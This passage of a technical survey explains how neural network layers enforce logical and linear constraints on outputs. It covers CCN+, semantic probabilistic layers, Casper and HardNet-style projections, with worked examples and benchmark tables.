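*Synthetic Neurosymbolic Task Generation with Controlled Constraint Complexity* (2026), which uses CCN+ as one of its test methods, explains that the layer starts from a fixed order of all the labels. In the compile phase, which runs once, CCN+ turns each clause into a rule that constrains the clause's last label in that order. For example, "not red, or not green" becomes "red → not green" if red comes before green, and "green → not red" if green comes first. In the apply phase, the layer goes through the labels in order and adjusts each one to satisfy the rules that constrain it. Each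 rule depends only on labels that are already settled, so loops can't arise.

Going through the labels in order isn't enough, because the layer could reach a label that it has to switch both on and off. Suppose the clauses are "not crossing, or pedestrian" and "not car, or not pedestrian", and the order is car, crossing, pedestrian. If the network predicts both "car" and "crossing", the first clause requires "pedestrian" to be on and the second requires it to be off.

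The compile phase prevents this by working backwards through the order and eliminating one label at a time. Before it drops a label, it keeps whatever the clauses containing that label imply about the earlier ones. The textbook method for clauses is resolution, which joins a clause containing the label to one containing its negation and deletes the label from the result. Here it gives "not crossing, or not car", which becomes the rule "car → not crossing". The layer now switches "crossing" off before it gets to "pedestrian", which avoids the conflict. The guarantee works because any choice of earlier labels that satisfies the rules so far can be extended to the next label. If the requirements contradict each other, elimination ends in an impossible clause, which reveals the problem before the layer is used. The number of implied clauses can become very large, as expected from the hardness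 of the general problem.

The repaired output satisfies the rules, but a smaller change would sometimes have been enough. Suppose the network scores "car" at 0.51, barely above the threshold, and both "crossing" and "pedestrian" at 0.99. The layer keeps "car" because it comes first, then switches off the other two, even though they are compatible with each other and have much higher scores.

### How the order changes the repair

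A traffic light example shows how the order affects the repair. *PiShield* (Stoian, Tatomir and colleagues, 2024) gives four clauses for the labels "light", "red", "yellow" and "green". One requires a light to have at least one colour, and the other three prevent it from having two. The table shows the repair for two sets of raw scores under three orders, with a threshold of 0.5. Each set gives the scores for light, red, yellow and green.

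| Order | Two colours pass (0.9, 0.7, 0.1, 0.6) | No colour passes (0.9, 0.4, 0.2, 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Light, red, yellow, green | Light, red | Light, green |
| Light, green, yellow, red | Light, green | Light, red |
| Red, yellow, green, light | Red, green | No labels |

In the top row, when two colours pass, the layer accepts "light" and "red", and the rule "light, red → not green" then switches "green" off. When no colour passes, the layer accepts "light" and leaves "red" and "yellow" off, and the rule "light, not red, not yellow → green" then switches "green" on. The layer therefore outputs a green light, although green scored lower than red.

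If several colours pass, the earliest in the order wins, and if none passes, the last is the default. Red would be safer for a car in both cases, but no order of the colours achieves this. If red is first, another colour is the default, and if red is last, green overrides it when both pass.

When "light" comes last, the layer never changes a colour. If "red" and "green" both pass, it switches off "light" and leaves both colours on. This output satisfies all four clauses, because they apply only when there is a light. Three more clauses, saying that each colour implies a light, would rule it out. The original four match the informal description of a traffic light well, and the omission only becomes apparent when the layer produces an output like this.

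ROAD-R has similar requirements on a larger scale. Every box must have at least one of ten agent labels. If none of them passes the threshold, CCN+ has to switch on the last one in the order, unless another rule prevents it. Training through the layer, unlike adding it after training, should reduce these errors, because the loss penalises a wrong default and the network can learn to avoid triggering it.

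### Using the layer in practice

PiShield is a software package that adds these layers to networks written in PyTorch, a widely used library for neural networks. The user supplies the number of outputs and a text file with one requirement per line. Outputs have numbers, so if "light" is output 0, "red" output 1 and "green" output 3, the clause against a red and green light is

`not y_0 or not y_1 or not y_3`

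PiShield also accepts linear inequalities between numerical outputs. The example inequality file on PyPI's *PiShield* page begins with a line that sets the order of the outputs.

Users of the package can build the layer into a network and train the network with it in place, or apply the layer to the outputs of a network that is already trained. The second option takes only a few lines of code and doesn't require access to the weights, so it suits people who use a model that someone else trained.

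### Results on ROAD-R

The main test of CCN+ on driving video used six detectors, each with and without the layer. The score is frame-wise mean average precision, which averages the area under the precision-recall curve over the labels. A detected box counts as correct only if it overlaps the true box sufficiently. These are PyPI's results in percent, ordered by the size of the gain:

| Detector | Without the layer | Trained with the layer | Gain |
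|---|---|---|---|
| SlowFast | 29.73 | 31.88 | 2.15 |
| I3D | 29.30 | 30.98 | 1.68 |
| C2D | 26.34 | 27.93 | 1.59 |
| RCLSTM | 28.93 | 30.42 | 1.49 |
| RCGRU | 29.24 | 30.50 | 1.26 |
| RCN | 29.26 | 30.02 | 0.76 |
| Average | 28.80 | 30.29 | 1.49 |

Stoian and colleagues give the averages as 0.288 and 0.303 in their summary. All six detectors improved. The gain is modest, but the detectors also complied fully with the requirements, which ordinary detectors rarely did. CCN+ has also been tested outside driving. On 19 datasets, including ROAD-R, Giunchiglia and colleagues found that it outperformed both the same networks without the layer and the best earlier methods.

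These figures don't show how much of the gain comes from training through the layer. The detectors without the layer had no repair, so the gain could come from the repair, the training or both. The package's summary for gene functions compares training through the layer with post-processing, but its figures come from the 2020 C-HMCNN experiment, in which the type of repair changed along with the training.

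Post-processing can help by itself. Stoian's *Deep Learning with Requirements in the Real World* reports that a layer for numerical requirements, added only after training, still brought some improvement in the quality of synthetic tables of data. For ROAD-R, the choice of repair seems to matter a good deal. In the master's thesis *Combining Deep Learning and Logical Constraints on ROAD-R*, Packo (2024) designed post-processing that takes the detector's confidence into account. It consistently outperformed the post-processing from the original ROAD-R paper. Packo also tried to save time by briefly training already trained detectors with a penalty for broken requirements, but this brought no significant improvement. This result leaves open whether brief training through a constraint layer would work.

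### Other ways to choose a repair

A fixed order is quick, but it doesn't account for how confident the network is in each label. One alternative is KENN, a method from *Neural Networks Enhancement with Logical Knowledge* (Daniele and Serafini, 2020) that shares the correction among the labels of a clause. KENN adds a final layer that adjusts the network's predictions to fit the clauses better. For each clause, the layer spreads a fixed amount of change, equal to the clause's learned weight, over the labels and negated labels. Most of the change goes to the one already closest to being true. The layer applies these changes to the network's scores before they are converted to values between 0 and 1.

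For the stomach rule with scores of 0.8 and 0.3, a weight of 1 lowers "stomach" to about 0.73 and raises "gastrointestinal system" to about 0.45, which still breaks the rule at a threshold of 0.5. A weight of 2 gives about 0.66 and 0.60, which satisfies it. Whether KENN repairs a violation therefore depends on the raw scores and the learned weights, so it is not a constraint layer in the sense used here. If the training data often contradict a clause, KENN can learn a weight near zero, leaving the clause with almost no effect, which is useful when the rule is doubtful but a defect when it must hold.

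Another approach is to search for the best compliant prediction. Dickens, Pryor and colleagues (2024), in *A Mathematical Framework and a Suite of Learning Techniques for Neural-Symbolic Systems*, describe systems that give every possible output an energy, a number that is low when the output fits both the network's scores and the rules. An optimisation program then searches for the output with the lowest energy. If the rules are strict conditions of the search, the result complies, and loops between labels cause no difficulty because the program handles all the labels together. With two colours at 0.7 and 0.6, such a system would normally keep the red light whatever the order of the labels. But it has to solve an optimisation problem for every input, whereas CCN+ does its most demanding computation once, in the compile phase.

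*Constraint-aware Learning of Probabilistic Sequential Models for Multi-Label Classification* (Buleshnyi, Zombori and colleagues, 2025) also uses a sequence, but a probabilistic one. The scores for individual labels go into a sequential model that produces a probability for every combination of labels (a joint distribution). The model can learn which labels tend to occur together, including patterns not written down as rules. In the paper's experiments, the model could use known requirements in training and enforce them when making predictions.

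*Casper* (2026) returns to the constraint layer and aims to guarantee compliance at scale, with no engineering beyond writing down the requirements. Its layer is based on projection, which replaces a point with the nearest allowed one. The network outputs variables with several possible values instead of separate yes-or-no labels, and predicts the most probable value for each variable. A traffic light could then be a single variable with the values "no light", "red", "yellow" and "green". It always has exactly one value, so it needs none of the four clauses, and a light with scores of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.3 for its colours comes out red without any repair. Requirements that link different variables, such as what an agent is and what it is doing, still need the layer.

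## How can a layer give forbidden label combinations zero probability?

CCN+ settles labels one at a time, so a "car" label that scores 0.51 can switch off "crossing" and "pedestrian" labels that both score 0.99. A layer can avoid this by comparing whole labellings, where a labelling is a complete choice of on or off for every label. *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (Ahmed, Teso and colleagues, 2022) presents a layer that does this, the semantic probabilistic layer (SPL). It starts with a probability for every labelling, sets the probabilities of forbidden labellings to zero and scales up the rest so that they add up to 1. If the three scores are independent probabilities, "crossing and pedestrian, no car" ends up with nearly all of the probability.

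### Removing the forbidden labellings

For an input *x* and a labelling *y*, the layer computes

*p*(*y* | *x*) = *q*(*y* | *x*) × *c*(*x*, *y*) / *Z*(*x*).

Here *q* is the network's distribution over labellings, and *c* is 1 if the labelling meets the requirements and 0 if it doesn't. *Z*(*x*) is the sum of *q* × *c* over all labellings, which is the probability that *q* gives to the allowed set. Dividing by *Z*(*x*) is called renormalising.

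Suppose the labels are "cat", "dog" and "animal", and that cat and dog each imply animal. The network gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.5 and treats them as independent, so the probability of a labelling is the product of the probabilities that each label is present or absent, as the labelling specifies. The labelling "cat, not dog, animal" has probability 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.24.

| Labels that are on | Raw probability | After the layer |
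|---|---|---|
| None | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| Animal | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| Cat, animal | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| Dog, animal | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Cat, dog, animal | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Cat | 0.24 | 0 |
| Dog | 0.04 | 0 |
| Cat, dog | 0.06 | 0 |

The values for the five allowed labellings add up to 0.66, and dividing each by 0.66 gives the last column. A label's marginal probability is the sum of the probabilities of the labellings that contain it. This is 0.50/0.66, or about 0.76, for "animal" and 0.30/0.66, or about 0.45, for "cat". The maximum-based hierarchy layer would set "animal" to 0.6 and leave "cat" unchanged. SPL changes both, because a high cat score makes an animal more likely and a middling animal score makes a cat less likely.

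The division requires *Z* to be above zero. If the network gave "cat" a probability of exactly 1 and "animal" exactly 0, every allowed combination would have zero probability, so *Z* would be zero. The functions that usually produce these probabilities never reach exactly 0 or 1, but rounding can produce those values.

Training minimises −ln *p*(*y* | *x*) for the correct labelling *y*. When *q* treats the labels as independent, the derivative of this loss with respect to a label's score (before the network converts it to a probability) is the label's marginal after the layer minus its correct value, 1 or 0. For an image of a cat, this gives −0.55 for "cat", −0.24 for "animal" and 0.15 for "dog". Training therefore raises the scores of true labels and lowers those of false ones, so SPL doesn't need a modified loss like the hierarchy layer's.

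### Turning the formula into a circuit

A program can list all eight labellings of three labels, but the 41 labels of the driving dataset ROAD-R have 2.2 trillion labellings, of which almost five million are allowed. SPL avoids listing them by using circuits, which are graphs of sums and products. A constraint circuit computes *c* from indicators such as [cat], which is 1 if "cat" is on, and [not cat], which is 1 if "cat" is off.

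To build one for the example, split the labellings by whether "animal" is on. If it is on, both rules hold whatever the other labels are. If it is off, "cat" and "dog" must be off too. Writing "or" as a sum and "and" as a product gives

[animal] × ([cat] + [not cat]) × ([dog] + [not dog]) + [not animal] × [not cat] × [not dog].

This is 1 for the five allowed labellings and 0 for the other three. To get *Z*, replace each indicator with its probability:

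0.5 × (0.6 + 0.4) × (0.2 + 0.8) + 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.66.

The calculation gives the correct total without listing any labellings. For larger formulas, Ahmed and colleagues used existing compilers, which find and reuse repeated parts. In the worst case, the circuit still grows exponentially with the size of the formula.

The shortcut requires the circuit to have certain properties, including decomposability, which means that the inputs of every product have no labels in common. The layer can then sum each factor separately and multiply the results. Multiplying the two rules directly would violate decomposability because both contain "animal". The cat rule holds with probability 0.7 and the dog rule with probability 0.9, so multiplying them gives 0.63, but the probability that both hold is 0.66.

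Smoothness means that the inputs of every sum cover the same labels, which is why the circuit includes the seemingly redundant factor ([cat] + [not cat]). Replacing every indicator with 1 gives 1 × 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the number of allowed labellings. Without the two factors of this kind, the result would be 2. Smoothness and decomposability together let a program compute *Z* and the marginals in time proportional to the size of the circuit.

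Determinism means that no labelling makes two inputs of the same sum non-zero. The main sum in the example is deterministic because "animal on" and "animal off" can't both hold. Adding the probabilities of "cat" and "dog" to get that of "cat or dog" would count images with both twice, giving 0.8 instead of the correct 0.68. The step-by-step compilation that Ahmed and colleagues give for these rules contains this error and also omits the labelling with "animal" alone. Following it literally would give *Z* = 0.56. Determinism also makes it possible to find the most probable labelling exactly, as Lazzari, Presutti and Vergari (2026) explain in *To Neuro-Symbolic Classification and Beyond by Compiling Description Logic Ontologies*.

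### Multiplying two circuits

The distribution *q* can also be a circuit. *Probabilistic Circuits as Reasoning Machines in Artificial Intelligence (Part I)* (2026) describes a probabilistic circuit as a neural network whose first layer contains simple distributions, each over a few variables, and whose higher layers compute products and sums with non-negative weights. In SPL, the main network supplies the weights and input probabilities, so *q* changes with each image while the circuit's graph stays fixed.

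The layer then has to multiply *q* by *c* without losing the properties that make summing easy. Compatibility ensures this. Two circuits are compatible if their products split the labels in the same way. If *q*₁ and *c*₁ cover one group of labels and *q*₂ and *c*₂ cover the rest, then

(*q*₁ × *q*₂) × (*c*₁ × *c*₂) = (*q*₁ × *c*₁) × (*q*₂ × *c*₂),

and the right-hand side is still decomposable. For two sums, the program multiplies every input of one by every input of the other. Repeating this down the graphs creates at most one new part for each pair of parts in the original circuits.

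Ahmed and colleagues' main theorem is that if *q* and *c* are smooth, decomposable and compatible, computing *p*(*y* | *x*), including the renormalisation, takes time at most proportional to the product of the two circuits' sizes. If both are also deterministic, the same bound applies to finding the most probable labelling. The bound is loose, since the combined circuit is usually smaller than that product.

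A distribution with independent labels is compatible with any constraint circuit, because it can be split along any grouping of the labels. The same is true of a mixture (a weighted average) of such distributions.

### The most probable labelling and the marginals

The layer outputs a distribution over labellings, and SPL predicts the most probable one. In a deterministic circuit, finding it only requires replacing every sum with a maximum. In the example, the "animal on" part gives 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.24 and the "animal off" part gives 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.16. The larger value belongs to "cat, animal", so SPL predicts that labelling. This prediction satisfies the requirements because every forbidden labelling has probability zero.

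Another way to get a prediction is to threshold the marginals at 0.5. Here that gives a different answer, "animal" alone, because the marginal for "cat" is 0.45. "Cat, animal" is the most likely to be entirely right, with a 36% chance compared with 24% for "animal" alone. But "animal" alone has the fewest wrong labels on average, 0.85 compared with 0.94 for "cat, animal".

Thresholding never violates a hierarchy, because every labelling that contains "cat" also contains "animal", so the marginal for "animal" is never lower. It can violate other requirements. Suppose a traffic light must have exactly one colour, and the marginals are 0.4 for red, 0.3 for yellow and 0.3 for green. A threshold of 0.5 gives the light no colour, and a threshold of 0.25 gives it all three. Choosing the most probable labelling, which is red alone, meets the requirement.

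Thresholding each label's probability at 0.5 can't break a clause with only two labels, leaving ties aside. Breaking it would require two conditions that each have probability above 0.5, so both would have to hold in some labelling with nonzero probability. But the layer gives every labelling that breaks the clause probability zero. This guarantee covers the 214 clauses in ROAD-R that forbid a pair of labels, but not the one that requires at least one of ten agents.

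A mixture is usually not deterministic, since several components can give the same labelling a positive probability. Taking maximums then only approximates the most probable labelling. Suppose that, after the forbidden labellings are removed, a mixture has two equally weighted components. One gives red 0.6 and yellow 0.4, and the other gives green 0.6 and yellow 0.4. Yellow is the most probable colour overall, at 0.4, but taking maximums compares the components separately and returns red or green, which each have a probability of 0.3. This can reduce accuracy, but the prediction still meets the requirements because forbidden labellings have a value of zero in every component.

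### One circuit or two

Ahmed and colleagues also describe a version that needs no multiplication. The network supplies weights for the inputs of each sum in the constraint circuit. Each sum's weights add up to 1, so the output is already normalised. In the cat example, the network would output three numbers: 0.76 for "animal on", then 0.6 for "cat" and 0.2 for "dog" within that part. This gives the same distribution as before, including a marginal of 0.76 × 0.6 ≈ 0.45 for "cat".

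The one-circuit version saves work, but the requirements determine how many weights it has, and that can be too few. Three numbers can't represent, for example, that photographs of animals often show a cat or a dog but rarely both. A layer can instead average several copies of the circuit with different weights, or do the same for the sums inside it. The result is no longer deterministic, so the most probable labelling can again only be approximated, but every copy still gives forbidden labellings zero probability.

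More copies don't always help. On a microalgae dataset, the share of validation examples with every label correct peaked at 54.7% with two copies and fell to 46.6% in one setting with eight. On most of the other datasets, four or eight copies did best by a small margin. Every setting tested had at least two copies, so the experiment doesn't show how well the plain circuit would have done.

With two circuits, the designer can enlarge *q* without changing the requirements. This is useful when the constraint circuit is already so large that the network would have difficulty supplying a weight for every connection. However, the layer must multiply the two circuits and renormalise the result for every input.

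### Finding paths

The best-known test of SPL uses terrain maps from the video game Warcraft II. The network receives an image of a 12 × 12 grid in which each kind of terrain has a weight. It must predict the path from the top left corner to the bottom right with the lowest total weight. Each of the 264 links between neighbouring squares has a label, and the links that are on must form a single path.

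Ahmed and colleagues trained the same image network, a ResNet-18, in three ways. The first version predicted labels independently and didn't use the requirement. The second added the semantic loss, a penalty based on the probability that the raw output complies, usually written −ln *Z* (about 0.42 in the cat example). The third used SPL, with two circuits and a mixture for *q*. The table also includes two smaller tasks: finding the shortest route through a 4 × 4 grid with missing links, and predicting a person's ranking of four kinds of sushi from their ranking of six others. An exact match means every label is correct.

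| Task | Method | Exact match | Compliant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warcraft | Independent labels | 55.0% | 56.9% |
| | Semantic loss | 59.4% | 61.2% |
| | SPL | 78.2% | 100% |
| Small grid | Independent labels | 5.6% | 7.0% |
| | Semantic loss | 28.5% | 75.2% |
| | SPL | 37.6% | 100% |
| Sushi | Independent labels | 1.0% | 2.7% |
| | Semantic loss | 15.0% | 69.8% |
| | SPL | 20.8% | 100% |

When the Warcraft network without SPL produced a valid path, it was almost always the correct one, so the network's main problem was broken paths. SPL always outputs a complete path, even for difficult maps, and seems to have found the correct one for about half of the maps on which the plain network failed. The sushi result shows the value of compliance more clearly, because a random valid ranking of the four items would be right 4.2% of the time (1 in 24), four times as often as the plain network.

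SPL loses its advantage when labels are scored separately. On Warcraft, its Hamming score, the share of individual labels that are correct, was 96.3%, compared with 97.7% for the other two methods. A useless path can outscore a valid one on this measure, because a path with one missing link has only one wrong label, while a valid path that takes a different route may have twenty. Ahmed and colleagues found that SPL's wrong paths usually had about the same path cost as the best one.

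To stay manageable in size, the Warcraft circuit allows only paths shorter than 29 steps, a limit based on the training set. If a new map's lowest-weight path had 29 or more steps, SPL could never predict it. Any requirement that is too strict rules out correct answers in this way. If a training example's correct labelling is forbidden, that labelling has probability zero and the example's loss is infinite.

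The risk matters more as people begin to generate requirements automatically. In *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors*, Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues (2026) used language models to translate written descriptions into formulas for SPL. The formulas were often close to those of human experts, and some errors had little effect on predictions. The team paid particular attention to the share of truly valid labellings that a formula allows, because SPL can't predict a labelling that the formula wrongly excludes. A formula that is too permissive is less harmful, since the network can still learn to avoid the extra labellings.

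### Hierarchies again

Ahmed and colleagues also compared the one-circuit SPL with C-HMCNN, the hierarchy layer that takes maximums, on 12 of its datasets. Both always comply, so the comparison is only about accuracy. These are seven of the results:

| Dataset | Exact match, C-HMCNN | Exact match, SPL | Hamming, C-HMCNN | Hamming, SPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cellcycle (genes) | 3.05% | 3.79% | 98.26% | 97.84% |
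| Seq (genes) | 5.24% | 7.98% | 98.31% | 97.66% |
| Spo (genes) | 1.97% | 1.92% | 98.23% | 98.17% |
| Diatoms (microalgae) | 48.21% | 58.71% | 99.75% | 99.64% |
| Enron (emails) | 5.97% | 8.18% | 94.10% | 93.19% |
| ImCLEF07A (medical images) | 79.75% | 86.08% | 99.40% | 99.35% |
| ImCLEF07D (medical images) | 76.47% | 81.06% | 98.06% | 98.07% |

SPL had significantly more exact matches on 11 of the 12 datasets and about the same on Spo. Its Hamming score was slightly lower on 11 datasets and slightly higher on ImCLEF07D. This is expected because SPL predicts the most probable labelling, which is meant to get every label right at once.

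The Hamming score isn't very informative on the gene datasets, because each gene has so few functions that predicting no labels at all would score around 98%. Exact match is limited too, because it treats a prediction with one wrong function out of ten the same as one with all ten wrong, and on the gene datasets both methods get fewer than one in ten predictions exactly right. Ahmed and colleagues didn't report the area under the precision-recall curve, the measure on which C-HMCNN was known for doing well, so their results don't show which method ranks uncertain labels better.

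### What independent labels can't express

Many methods for enforcing rules assume that the labels are independent once the input is known. *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2024) uses a traffic light to show the effect of this assumption. A network trained with the semantic loss has to make "red and green" impossible. With independent labels, the probability of both is the product of their separate probabilities, which is zero only if one of them is zero. The network must therefore become certain that the light isn't red or certain that it isn't green, even if the image gives no reason to prefer either. The paper proves that, for every formula, the loss reaches its minimum only when the network is certain about enough labels to satisfy the formula by themselves.

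The proof doesn't apply to SPL, because renormalising partly solves the problem. If *q* gives red and green 0.9 each, the forbidden combination of both has a raw probability of 0.81. After the layer, "red only" and "green only" have 0.47 each, and "neither" has 0.05. The layer can therefore represent uncertainty between the two colours, but only if the raw output gives both a probability close to 1. As with C-HMCNN, the raw output means little without the layer.

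The layer still cannot represent other dependencies between labels. In the cat example, suppose that half of the animal pictures show only a cat and half show only a dog. If the labels are independent, each with probability 0.5, the layer predicts both animals in a quarter of these pictures and neither in another quarter, because the requirements allow both cases. A mixture with two components, one for cats and one for dogs, solves this.

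Treating the labels as independent does no harm if the input determines every label. *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* (2025) points out that the input often doesn't, for example when something blocks part of a self-driving car's view. It adds that training may not find the right answer even when a model with independent labels could represent it.

Experiments from 2026 suggest that learning how labels depend on each other can considerably improve exact match. Lazzari and colleagues generated four datasets from an ontology, a formal description of what kinds of things exist and how they can be related, and trained networks on 1,000 examples each. The semantic loss brought compliance to 98% or more, but with the best penalty weight its exact match stayed within about a percentage point of the plain network's. SPL raised exact match from 13.4% to 21.9%, from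 30.6% to 50.0%, from 6.1% to 25.6% and from 16.4% to 29.1%. The plain network's compliance figures look unreliable because on two datasets they are lower than its exact match, which is impossible if the correct labels comply.

*Synthetic Neurosymbolic Task Generation with Controlled Constraint Complexity* tests a model that has no access to the rules and predicts labels in sequence, each depending on the earlier ones. On random formulas with two clauses per label, its exact match was 7.5 percentage points higher than that of a model that predicts labels independently. It doesn't guarantee compliance, but its violation rate was 1.1%, compared with 10.5% for the independent model. Replacing each of the independent model's predictions with the nearest compliant one raised exact match by 3.9 points, and CCN+ raised it by 1.0. The test didn't include SPL, but the sequential model's results suggest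 that some of SPL's accuracy comes from modelling dependencies between labels and not from the rules themselves.

### Larger problems

SPL's Warcraft circuit had a size of about ten billion, and *A-NeSI* (2022) reports that the method timed out on a 30 × 30 map. Some later work reduces the computation that circuits require. *KLay* (2024) rearranges them into layers that graphics processors can evaluate in parallel. *Semantic Strengthening of Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2023) avoids compiling all the requirements together by starting with separate circuits and, during training, joining the pairs whose separation harms the approximation most. *A Probabilistic Neuro-symbolic Layer for Algebraic Constraint Satisfaction* (2025) extends the probabilistic approach to real numbers.

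*Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2025) argues that a mixture can express only as much as its number of components allows, and that compiling the rules limits it further. The paper replaces the mixture with a model that starts with every variable hidden and reveals a few at a time. The model predicts variables independently within each step, but each step depends on what earlier steps revealed, so the final result can contain complicated dependencies between variables.

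The model found a lowest-cost path on 99.4% of 12 × 12 Warcraft maps and 97.4% of 30 × 30 maps. These figures aren't comparable with SPL's 78.2%, because the network predicts only the cost of each square, and Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest paths, then computes the route. The route is valid whatever the costs are. This works well when such an algorithm exists, but most sets of requirements have none.

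*Casper* keeps the harder task of predicting the path itself. Its layer goes through the variables one at a time, finds the values that earlier choices still permit, and selects the one with the highest raw probability. If a forbidden value has a higher probability, the layer adjusts the probabilities just enough to rank the selected value first. For example, if a shape must be yellow and the network gives yellow 0.3 and another colour 0.5, the layer moves both to about 0.4, with yellow slightly higher.

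| Method | Cheapest path, 12 × 12 | Valid path, 12 × 12 | Cheapest path, 30 × 30 | Valid path, 30 × 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 59.7% | 62.5% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| CCN+ | 74.2% | 100% | Timed out | Timed out |
| SPL | Timed out | Timed out | Timed out | Timed out |
| Casper | 78.7% | 100% | 12.1% | 100% |

SPL timed out even on the small maps, which it had handled in 2022. The timeouts are partly due to the new set-up, which limited SPL to five seconds per training example and represented a path as a sequence of squares, whereas Ahmed and colleagues had represented it by the links between squares. The results on the large maps are still a clear advance in compliance, though only about one in eight valid paths has the lowest total weight.

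Most of the benefit didn't depend on training with the layer. Adding Casper to an already trained network produced the minimum-weight path on 78.3% of the small maps, almost the same as training with it. Training with Casper and then removing it reduced this to 57.8%, slightly below the plain network.

Casper is faster because it returns to processing one variable at a time. As a result, it doesn't define a probability for a labelling as a whole, and its output depends on the order of the variables, as CCN+'s does.

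## How can numerical predictions be kept within linear and convex limits?

Networks also predict quantities, such as a force, a share of a budget or a blood value, and limits on quantities are usually inequalities. For example, a table of patient data may have columns for each patient's maximum and minimum levels of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. The maximum must be at least the minimum. If a network predicts a maximum of 12 and a minimum of 14, a layer can raise the maximum to 14, lower the minimum to 12, or move both to 13. Repair is harder when dozens of limits share outputs, because fixing one can break another.

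### Linear limits, convex sets and projection

A linear inequality compares a weighted sum of the outputs with a constant. The haemoglobin rule is maximum − minimum ≥ 0, with weights 1 and −1. If each prediction is a point in a plane, the rule allows the half-plane on one side of the line where the two values are equal, including the line itself. Several inequalities allow only the region where all their half-planes overlap. An equality is equivalent to two inequalities, one in each direction.

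A set is convex if the straight segment between any two of its points stays inside it. The region where half-planes overlap is always convex, and so is a disc. The set of values allowed by the rule "below 5 or above 10" is not convex, because it includes 4 and 12 but not 8, which lies halfway between them. If the allowed set is convex and closed (includes its boundary), every raw output has exactly one nearest allowed point, which orthogonal projection returns.

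For a single inequality *a*·*y* ≤ *b*, where *a*·*y* is the weighted sum, the projection of a raw output *z* is

*P*(*z*) = *z* − *a* × max(0, *a*·*z* − *b*) / ‖*a*‖².

Here ‖*a*‖² is the sum of the squared weights. The haemoglobin rule has *a* = (−1, 1) and *b* = 0. For (12, 14), the weighted sum is 2, which is 2 too high, and ‖*a*‖² is also 2. The layer therefore subtracts (−1, 1) and returns (13, 13). If the raw output already complies, the maximum in the formula is 0 and the layer leaves it unchanged.

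*PoSafeNet* (2026), a method for safe control, uses this formula as a building block for handling several limits in sequence. Applying it to one limit after another can fail, because meeting a later limit may break an earlier one. Suppose a second rule caps the maximum at 12.5. Projecting (12, 14) onto the first rule gives (13, 13), and projecting that onto the second gives (12.5, 13), which breaks the first. The nearest point that satisfies both is (12.5, 12.5).

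### Repairing one variable at a time

*How Realistic Is Your Synthetic Data?* (Stoian, Dyrmishi and colleagues, 2024) presents a layer for networks that generate artificial tables, which can stand in for real data that are scarce or private. It works like CCN+, but with numbers. The layer goes through the columns in an order the user chooses and moves each value only as far as the limits require. For example, if the network predicts a minimum of 14 and a maximum of 12, the layer lowers the minimum to 12 when the maximum comes first, or raises the maximum to 14 when the minimum comes first.

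As with CCN+, the layer must avoid setting an early value that leaves no valid value for a later one. Suppose the minimum must also be at least 5, and the layer handles the maximum first. If the raw output has a maximum of 4 and a minimum of 6, keeping the maximum at 4 would require a minimum that is at least 5 and at most 4.

Fourier-Motzkin elimination prevents the values chosen for earlier variables from leaving a later one with no valid value. It runs once, before the layer is used, and works backwards from the last variable. For each variable, it requires every lower bound to be no greater than every upper bound, then drops that variable and moves to the one before it. For example, 5 ≤ minimum and minimum ≤ maximum combine into 5 ≤ maximum. When the layer runs, it therefore raises a predicted maximum of 4 to 5. The minimum can then only be 5, so the output is (5, 5).

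This also proves that the output meets the limits. The interval for each variable can't be empty, because the elimination has already restricted the earlier variables to values that keep every lower bound at or below every upper bound. If a limit is strict, as in "above 5", the implementation moves the value past the boundary by the smallest positive number the computer can represent.

Stoian and colleagues prove that, when none of the limits is a strict inequality, no other compliant output is at least as close to the raw output in every column as the layer's output. This is a weak condition, since (12, 12), (13, 13) and (14, 14) can all meet it for the same raw output. The user's ordering of the columns determines which one the layer returns, and they suggest an order that minimizes changes to the columns the network already models well.

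Eliminating a variable that has ten lower bounds and ten upper bounds produces 100 new inequalities, and in the worst case the total grows exponentially. This exponential growth didn't occur on the six datasets that Stoian and colleagues used, which have 4 to 31 requirements each. In 29 of 30 comparisons, the layer added at most 0.03 seconds to the time to generate 1,000 rows.

Without the layer, the five generators tested often produced rows that broke the requirements. On WiDS, the dataset with the haemoglobin columns, between 78.2% and 99.9% of generated rows broke at least one. With the layer, no generated row broke a requirement on any dataset. To measure how useful the rows were, the team trained classifiers on them and tested these on real data. The table gives the average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, over the five classification datasets.

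| Generator | No layer | Layer added after training | Trained with the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| WGAN | 0.463 | 0.462 | 0.483 |
| TableGAN | 0.330 | 0.328 | 0.375 |
| CTGAN | 0.517 | 0.512 | 0.516 |
| TVAE | 0.497 | 0.495 | 0.507 |
| GOGGLE | 0.344 | 0.348 | 0.409 |

Adding the layer after training made almost no difference to this score. Training with it improved the score for four of the five generators, by 0.010 to 0.065. Both versions are equally compliant, so the gain must come from the network adapting to the layer. *Beyond the convexity assumption* (Stoian and Giunchiglia, 2025) extends the layer to regions that are not convex or even connected.

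The method assumes that the limits' coefficients are fixed. If they change with the input, the elimination has to run again for every input, which is usually too slow.

### HardNet's closed-form correction

Min and Azizan (2024), in *HardNet*, avoid elimination by correcting all the outputs at once. They write the limits as *l* ≤ *Ay* ≤ *u*. Each row of the matrix *A* holds the weights of one limit, and the vectors *l* and *u* hold the lower and upper bounds, which can be infinite. All three may depend on the input. The layer computes

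*P*(*z*) = *z* + *A*⁺ [max(0, *l* − *Az*) − max(0, *Az* − *u*)],

where *A*⁺ = *A*ᵀ(*AA*ᵀ)⁻¹ is the pseudoinverse of *A*. The square brackets contain the amount by which each weighted sum has to rise or fall, and *A*⁺ converts those amounts into changes to the outputs.

The output satisfies the bounds because *AA*⁺ is the identity matrix. Multiplying the formula by *A* therefore gives *Az* plus the amounts in the brackets, which is *Az* with every out-of-bounds entry moved to its nearest bound. For the haemoglobin rule alone, *A* is (1, −1), the weighted sum has to rise by 2, and the result is (13, 13), the same as the projection.

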